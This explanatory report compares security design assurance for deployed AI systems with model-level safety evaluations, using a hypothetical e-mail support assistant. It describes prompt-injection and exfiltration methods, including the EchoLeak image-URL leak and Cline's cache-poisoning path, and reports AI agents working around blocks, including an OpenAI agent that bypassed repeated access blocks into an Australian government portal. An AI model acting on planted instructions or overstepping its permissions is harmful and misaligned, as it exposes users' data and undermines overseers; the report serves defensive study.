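# Security Design Assurance for Deployed AI Systems Compared with Model-Level Safety Evaluation

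## What is security assurance, and what counts as a deployed AI system?

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets stated security requirements against stated threats. Governments and manufacturers have sought it since the 1980s for products such as operating systems and payment terminals. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because companies now connect language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next fragment, to their mailboxes and customer databases. Someone must then judge whether the resulting system will withstand deliberate abuse.

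Two kinds of evidence inform that decision. Security design assurance covers the whole system as its owner has built and deployed it, including what the model can read, what it can do and which software checks its actions. A model-level safety evaluation tests a model's behaviour, capabilities or resistance to misuse, and the testers report the results as properties of the model, usually without reference to a particular deployment. People often confuse the two, partly because "the AI" can mean the model or everything around it.

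### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, considered without the software around it. A deployed AI system is a model in use, with its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, infrastructure and operators.

The literature has not settled the boundary between an AI model and an AI system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found inconsistent definitions of both terms. They define a model as the trained parameters, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, plus the architecture needed to compute with them. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation, contains no trained parameters and so belongs to the system, as does a database from which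 the software fetches documents. Input and output filters are harder to classify, because a filter produced by training may count as part of a model, while a fixed list of forbidden words does not. European Union law draws roughly the same line. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

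Suppliers often use "model" more loosely, to mean a bundle of model, safety filters and system prompt. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the older label for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes product-level filtering. A published evaluation of a "model" may therefore cover some of the supplier's surrounding components, but it won't cover those a customer adds when building on top of them.

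Many of these additions are tools, which are functions, such as a database query, that the model can call to read or change something outside itself. An agent is an AI system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. EU law does not define the term, but the European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

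Who runs which part depends on how the company obtained its model. *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the software security community OWASP's AI Exchange, describes three common arrangements. With a hosted model, the supplier operates the model and its servers, while the customer remains responsible for the application, the prompts, the retrieved data, the tool permissions and the monitoring. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is also responsible for patching, isolation and checking that the files are genuine. A company that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data and the release decision. Real products mix these arrangements, so the guide recommends recording an owner for each component. It also warns that security conclusions about a model "do not automatically apply" to the application, tools or deployment around it.

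### A support assistant

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' e-mail. It rents a hosted language model, and anyone can write to its support address. The company's software places each incoming message after the system prompt and sends the combined text to the model. The model can respond by requesting one of two tools, one that looks up a customer's record and one that sends an e-mail. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until a reply has gone out. No employee approves the individual steps.

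| Part | In the support assistant | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its servers | A general-purpose language model, reached over the internet | The supplier |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, refunds and confidentiality | The company |
| Data sources | The support mailbox and the customer database | The company, though strangers write the e-mail |
| Tools | Record look-up and sending e-mail | The company |
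| Permissions | Read access to every customer record; sending to any address | The company |
| Application software | Code that assembles the model's input, executes tool requests and keeps logs | The company |
| Operators | Engineers who maintain the assistant and staff who handle complaints | The company |

The security architecture is the arrangement of these components, permissions, data flows and controls, and it determines what an attacker can reach. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A stranger's e-mail crosses one when it enters the model's input. A customer record crosses another on its way to the supplier's servers, and the model's output crosses a third when the company's software turns it into an action.

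*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines least privilege as giving a component only the permissions its task needs. The permissions here exceed that, because answering one customer does not require read access to every customer's data.

The owner most wants to prevent customer records from reaching an outsider. OWASP AI Exchange, drawing on the programmer Simon Willison, lists what such a leak requires: attacker-controlled data in the model's input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the assistant's normal work involves all three.

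### Safety and security

Safety, in the broad sense, means freedom from harm whatever the cause, while security means resistance to a deliberate attacker. If the assistant confuses two customers with the same surname and mails one of them the other's address, that is a safety failure without an attacker. If a stranger words an e-mail so that the assistant gives the address away, security has failed as well. The damage is the same in both cases, but the likelihood differs. A mistake that one e-mail in a million triggers will seldom happen by accident, but an attacker who finds that e-mail can send it repeatedly.

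Authors distinguish safety from security in different ways. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as covering only unintended harm and security as covering only intentional attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against attackers requires a secret key. They note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report instead counts malicious use under safety.

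Security work can also cover failures that involve no attacker. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, list both hackers and accidents as examples of threat agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes security rules that block a prohibited action whether it results from manipulation, a model error or a misaligned objective. A buyer therefore learns little from whether an evaluation is labelled "safety" or "security", and has to check whether the testers behaved like attackers.

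### Assurance and security are different things

Security is a property of a system, and assurance concerns what people can show about that property. The support assistant might go a year without losing a record because its design is sound or because nobody tried to steal one. The two cases look the same from the outside. Only a sound design could give the company grounds for confidence, and the company would still have to produce evidence that the design is sound.

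NIST's *Security Assurance*, a glossary page from the US standards institute, collects six definitions, five of which depend on the word "grounds". Another entry, NIST's *System Assurance*, is stricter and requires justified confidence that the system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. A system built around a language model probably cannot meet that standard. A defensible claim has to be narrower, for example that no record leaves the company except to the customer concerned, even when a stranger controls the text of the incoming mail.

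To state such a claim, the company needs a threat model, a record of what it wants to protect, who might attack it, which routes they could use, and what the company is assuming. To defend the claim, it needs an assurance case, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called residual risk, and a named person has to accept it.

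A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. The Common Criteria call controls sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed, and correct if they do work as claimed. Suppose the company adds a policy enforcement point, which is conventional software that uses fixed rules to allow or block each action the model proposes. Its single rule is that the assistant may reply only to the address that wrote in. Engineers could test that rule for months and find no fault. But if an outsider wrote in and got the assistant to include somebody else's record in its reply, the rule would allow it, because the reply would go to the outsider's own address. The control is correct but insufficient, and more testing of the rule would not reveal the problem.

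Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that testing is not enough to assure AI systems in general, and that engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. They observe that as more of a system consists of AI, attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", meaning attempts to make the model itself trustworthy. They think this is backwards, but concede that where the model does nearly all the work, the external checks may also have to use AI. Their two-page position paper offers arguments but no measurements.

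Governments began grading such evidence to decide which products to buy. The US Department of Defense issued criteria in 1983, later known as the Orange Book, for selecting computers to handle classified information, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint set in 1990. The Common Criteria largely replaced both. A Common Criteria evaluation is based on a security target, a document that sets out the assets, threats, assumptions and controls for one product. A companion volume of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, "functionally tested", evaluators test the product against its specification and can do so without the developer's help. Level 2 adds design information and the developer's own test results. Level 4 adds examination of the implementation, such as source code, and is the highest level at which reworking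 an existing product line is likely to make economic sense. Level 5 requires semi-formal design methods and resistance to attackers of moderate ability. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, which does not by itself mean that the product is more secure.

Common Criteria evaluators treat the assumptions about a product's surroundings as true and do not test them, although they should notice unrealistic ones. This older limitation also applies to AI. If the support assistant's security target assumed that only honest customers write in, the evaluation would be easy but the certificate would be worthless. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which in May replaced the 2022 edition of the international standard's first part, warns buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties evaluated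 and the methods used.

### Prompt injection

It would be unrealistic to assume that the support assistant merely reads incoming e-mail, because the text can also change what the assistant does. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it act against the intentions of the system's developer or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and any e-mail to the support assistant could contain it.

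Older systems had the same weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, says the fix was to move the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a name. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why that fix does not work for language models. Natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a SQL parser tell code from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

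The model processes a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and its only operation is predicting the next one. The system prompt, the stranger's e-mail and the customer record all arrive in that sequence. Developers mark the parts with labels such as "user" or "tool output", but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and delimiters "do not create a hard security boundary".

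Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how little the labels affect which speaker a model attributes text to. They trained small classifiers to detect this attribution from the model's internal activity, using texts that were identical except for their labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation with one open-weight model. Passages in the style of one particular role scored 85 per cent for that role with the right labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent with wrong ones. The model was going by the style of the text, which an attacker fully controls even without being able to change the labels.

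Better training can lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. But *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The result might not apply to a different architecture. It also doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become or what the software around the model could still stop. Ordinary computers also keep code and data in shared memory, and engineers made them defensible by enforcing the separation from outside the program.

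David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged outsider can manipulate it into using. He therefore recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule of thumb that came out of a public exchange between Willison and another developer. The company's assistant breaks this rule because it can open every customer's record and anyone can steer it by sending a message.

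## What can a safety evaluation of a model establish?

The company behind the support assistant did not train its model and cannot inspect it, so its first evidence about the model will probably be the supplier's system card, a collection of test results published with each release. System cards have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to political bias.

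The tests most relevant to safety measure how much a model could help someone do serious harm, whether it refuses harmful requests, how it behaves when nobody is attacking it, and whether text from outsiders can redirect it. Finding a capability or weakness in any of these tests proves that it exists, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the testers may not have looked in the right place.

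### Dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computers or cause comparable harm. Testers remove restraints because they want to know the worst case. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards. It then releases the finished model in two configurations with identical weights (trained parameters). Fable, for general use, blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted customers, is more permissive. In this report's terms, they are one model in two systems, and Anthropic notes which system it evaluated in each test.

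The biology tests of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show what such an evaluation involves. Teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results from the system card. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

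Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. The test scores informed this judgement but did not determine it. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

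When an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, the supplier mostly learns how strong its other protections need to be. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, which it says combine trained refusals, classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous exchanges) and later detection of abusers.

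All of this provides little evidence about the support assistant. The model could leak a customer's address without rare expertise, by looking up a record and sending an e-mail, and the company has given it tools for both.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

In a refusal test, testers send the model harmful requests and count how often it responds safely. They usually send harmless requests on similar subjects too, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly and be useless. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the main model without the safeguards it uses in production, and says these tests measure only one layer of its protection.

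OpenAI's evaluation of Astra uses two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that were told to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. Astra refused far more often than the earlier models, but the comparison favours Astra because the prompts were designed to break those models. In the second kind of test, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI scores this test by worst case, so for a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*.

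Good results are evidence that the model's refusals hold up against people trying to extract harmful help. They don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. They also apply only to requests that are recognisably harmful. A request to send Mrs Jones her own record is ordinary customer service, and an attacker who wants that record will make the request look ordinary. Prompt injections also have different victims from jailbreaks. In a jailbreak the user wants something the developer forbids, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker turns the model against the user or the company running it.

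### Behavioural audits

Behavioural audits test what a model tends to do when it could misbehave without an attacker's help. Anthropic puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the company's most comprehensive test of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions.

Two of OpenAI's tests measure how often a model tries to get around an obstacle. In one, another model has just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. In the other, the obstacle is a warning from the environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so the training could not have prepared Astra for them specifically.

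That is decent evidence that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol did. It is weaker evidence about any particular workplace, and OpenAI warns that seeing no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its own assessment, the possibility that this evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

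Monitoring real use can catch some behaviour that evaluations miss. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. Even several thousand simulated scenarios would usually miss behaviour that rare, unless their designers had set out to provoke it.

One of OpenAI's evaluations resembles the support assistant's work quite closely. Testers gave Astra tasks in realistic e-mail, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The rate of data exfiltration (data going where it should not) was 4.3 per cent, and it was about the same, 4.5 per cent, with an added policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. OpenAI made these tasks hard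 on purpose, so the rates are not a forecast, but the assistant also works with similar-looking records and an outgoing mail tool, and it has no user at hand to ask.

### Prompt-injection tests

In a prompt-injection test, testers plant instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, then give the agent an ordinary task and count how often it carries out the planted instructions. This test comes closest to measuring what the company needs to know. The results vary greatly with the setting, the number of attempts and whether the supplier's added safeguards are on.

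In February 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported one supplier's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. In May, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, where safeguards made a much larger difference. The September figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from 1,810 attacks curated by the security firm Gray Swan, covering coding, computer use and other tools.

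| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |
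| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Models improved quickly during the year. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 27.0 per cent on the benchmark where Astra scored 8.5. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Before using these figures to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, a buyer would need to check that both companies' models faced the same attacks with the same protections.

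A new model can improve in some respects and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says this situation is when the instructions are in text that staff paste into the conversation themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text in user messages among the model's behavioural differences.

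This could matter a good deal to the support company, whose software places each stranger's e-mail directly after the system prompt, where a user's message would normally go. The model probably processes the e-mail more like pasted text than like a web page fetched by a tool, so the improved figures for web pages may not apply.

Researchers have also criticised how suppliers present such results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

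### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still lead to a high chance of a breach, because an attacker can easily send more e-mails. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can establish. Suppose the company sends its assistant 300 malicious e-mails and none works. The true success rate *p* might still be above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of 300 would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

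(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

If no attack succeeds in testing, the upper bound on the attack success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a successful attack, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would give an attacker who sends 100 e-mails a 63 per cent chance of a breach. Bringing that chance below 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a success. Opus 5 had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent. That bound would hold only if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, which they were not.

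Readers of system cards also need to check what a percentage counts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that attackers succeeded against this older model 63 per cent of the time when they had 100 attempts. Anthropic published a rate of 1.4 per cent for the same model with improved safeguards, also against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Besides coming from different tests, the two figures measure different things. Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts works, while Anthropic's is the share of all individual attacks that worked. OpenAI's results for Astra contain a similar pair. The model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections in internal tests, counted per query, which sounds far better than Gray Swan's result that 8.5 per cent of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts.

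Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the independence formula predicts. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, from which the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The Decoder reports 33.6 and 63 per cent. The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If half of all attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten and none succeed in the other nine, the average success rate per attempt is 5 per cent, but the success rate after 100 attempts is only 10 per cent. This offers a company only limited reassurance, because it runs one particular deployment and doesn't know in advance whether that deployment is one of the weak ones.

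### Attackers who adapt

Independence also implies that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. This would be true of an attacker who picked e-mails at random from a list. But a person would read the assistant's reply, work out what went wrong and change the wording, so the chance of success would rise with each attempt.

Adaptation also undermines the 300-trial bound. The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tester's 300, and a competent attacker will look for one the tester did not think of. Running more trials from the same source tightens the bound but does not extend it to such attacks.

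Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much adapting attacks to a defence changes their success rate. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They included added prompt instructions, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and hidden test signals that an injection would disturb. The researchers attacked each defence with methods that propose an attack, score the result and use the score to improve the next proposal. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

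More than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two prompt-based defences had let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through over 95 per cent once the attacker could adapt. The most resistant detector still failed 71 per cent of the time. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers could compare automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the contestants collectively succeeded in all.

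The attackers in this study had advantages that a stranger writing to the support address would lack. They had large computing budgets, and in the detector experiments they could see the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them these advantages to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. But the human contestants succeeded with only limited information about the target.

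The 90 per cent figure is not a prediction for the models of late 2026. Nasr and colleagues observed that training had made image-recognition models robust only when developers generated new, optimised attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker in roughly this way, which may explain part of Astra's improvement. The resulting robustness is presumably still limited to the kinds of attack used in training. The study also does not establish how well architectural defences work, because none of the 12 defences restricts which records or tools a fooled model can reach.

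A test cannot prove that a defence is robust. At best, it can show that skilled people who knew how the defence worked tried hard to break it and failed. A success rate in a system card is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also says who the attackers were, what they knew and whether they could adapt their attacks.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a more basic objection to model evaluation. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that most questions about misuse cannot be answered by examining the model alone. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive e-mail to steal passwords or money. A phishing e-mail mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link, as many honest e-mails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a model could reliably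 refuse to write phishing e-mails only if it refused to write any e-mail.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in e-mail scanners. They would keep red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but use it as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think asking whether a model can be misused is pointless because the answer is always yes.

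Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as prompt injection. It still fits the support assistant fairly well. Sending out a customer's address is correct if the recipient is that customer and a breach otherwise, even if the email is word for word the same. The company's software can look up who is entitled to the record, but the model has only the text in its input, part of which the attacker may have written.

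They allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful in any context, so a model should refuse to produce them. Their example from biology is less convincing now. In 2024 they played down the danger of models giving information to bioterrorists, because the information was already online and finding it wasn't one of the hard steps. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model still often can't tell legitimate biology from preparation for an attack, but mistakes can now do more harm, which strengthens the case for restricting the model even if this hinders some honest researchers.

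*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a reasonable correction to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but less of a correction to the essay itself, which says outright that aligning and red-teaming models is not useless. The two pieces also address somewhat different questions. Cullen's is about where developers should intervene, and training a model to resist injection is clearly worth doing. For assurance, the question is whether testing the model can determine if a given deployment is safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that it can't when the harm depends on context.

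It is also somewhat odd to call a test score a property of the model, because the score depends partly on the testers' choices. Testers have to choose a prompt and a rule for selecting each token, and to test an agent they also have to supply tools and the software that runs them. The same weights will get different arithmetic scores depending on whether the tester demands an immediate answer, allows step-by-step working or provides a calculator. Developers usually look for the setup that scores best, so a published capability score reflects roughly the best system they managed to build around the model, and someone else may build a better one.

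A model's safety scores also depend on the setting in which it is tested. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent when the testers added the policy on asking for approval to its instructions, with no change to the weights. The same policy barely altered Astra's rate of data exfiltration, so a deployer can't assume that an instruction that reduced one problem in one model will reduce a different problem in another.

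A published score therefore applies to a deployment only to the extent that the deployment resembles the supplier's test set-up. The support company will have to test its own combination of prompt, e-mail and tools.

### Where model evaluation is indispensable

Some decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, have to be made before there is a deployment to test. Once the weights are released, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to weaken its refusals. The developer cannot recall the files, and a deployer's controls don't protect the public if the deployer is the attacker. The main thing left to evaluate is what people could do with the weights. The tests have to come before the release and include versions of the model without refusals, since attackers will make such versions.

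For these decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already allow. In earlier work with a larger group of researchers, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding about software flaws predates models like Astra by more than two years, so a developer that wanted to release the weights of a comparably capable model would have to redo the estimate using new capability tests.

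Model evaluation is also necessary before a supplier uses a new model internally, when no customer controls exist yet. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass alignment evaluations before its staff can use them, and it further limited deployment for an initial period before making them more widely available as coding agents.

Deployers also depend on the model's behaviour whenever the harm lies in the text it writes. The support company can write a fixed rule that checks the address on every outgoing e-mail, but not one that recognises a veiled reference to suicide in a customer's complaint about a late refund, or that decides whether the reply is safe to send. For these judgements it has to rely on the model, a second model that reads the first one's output, or an employee.

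## Where have deployed AI systems failed?

Real systems with designs similar to the hypothetical support assistant's have failed for three kinds of reason: an attacker manipulated the model, the model acted badly without being attacked, or the conventional software around the model was weak. Of five incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026, four appear to have combined a problem in the model's behaviour with weak conventional software. The fifth involved only conventional software.

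### Manipulated models

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's e-mail and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack on it that researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker needed to send only one e-mail, and the victim did not have to click anything. The e-mail contained instructions to collect confidential details and write them into a web address, which Copilot followed when it took in the e-mail as background material. The software around Copilot then automatically requested an image from that address, and the request carried the details out.

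*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists the Microsoft controls that the attack on Copilot got past: a classifier for detecting prompt injections, a filter that removed links from Copilot's answers, and a list of web domains from which the page could load content. The domain list failed because one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from elsewhere. In the terms of the Common Criteria, that control was correct but insufficient, because it blocked unapproved domains but still let data reach an attacker through an approved one.

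Two trust boundaries had failed. A stranger's text entered the same input as the company's confidential documents, and the model's output reached the web without anyone approving it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which reflects what an attacker could have done, and reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen other products.

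At Cline, which makes a coding tool, the vulnerable model was one used internally. In December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort bug reports on its public GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands on the machine that processed it. Cline acknowledged in its *Post-mortem* that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

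The helper could edit bug reports and read the source code, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a cache with the job that released new versions of Cline every night. A cache is a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. An outsider who controlled the helper could leave tampered files in the cache. The release job would load them, which would let the outsider steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

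Security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February. It then removed the helper within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes the package, and the management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

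Cline explains how prompt injection could have exposed the token but does not say that the intruder got it that way. Cline calls the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the intruder changed nothing else of substance in the package. But Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, considers OpenClaw a security risk because it has broad access to the user's system and links to messaging platforms. Gooding's argument seems stronger. Cline's users were lucky that the intruder chose OpenClaw, because the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

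Cline has since abandoned the helper and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It has also replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific automated job. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 began inside OpenAI, with models that were being trained or tested rather than used by customers. But the models were working as agents, and the victims were outside organisations.

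On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, and that Australian officials said it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The website's own security was also weak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency its model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

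Much of the public criticism concerned the delay. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation activity. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public inbox. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised this response. The government also took time to respond. According to Bot Mutiny's timeline, officials read the e-mail the next day, took four more days to notify the national signals intelligence agency, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

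OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, and its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

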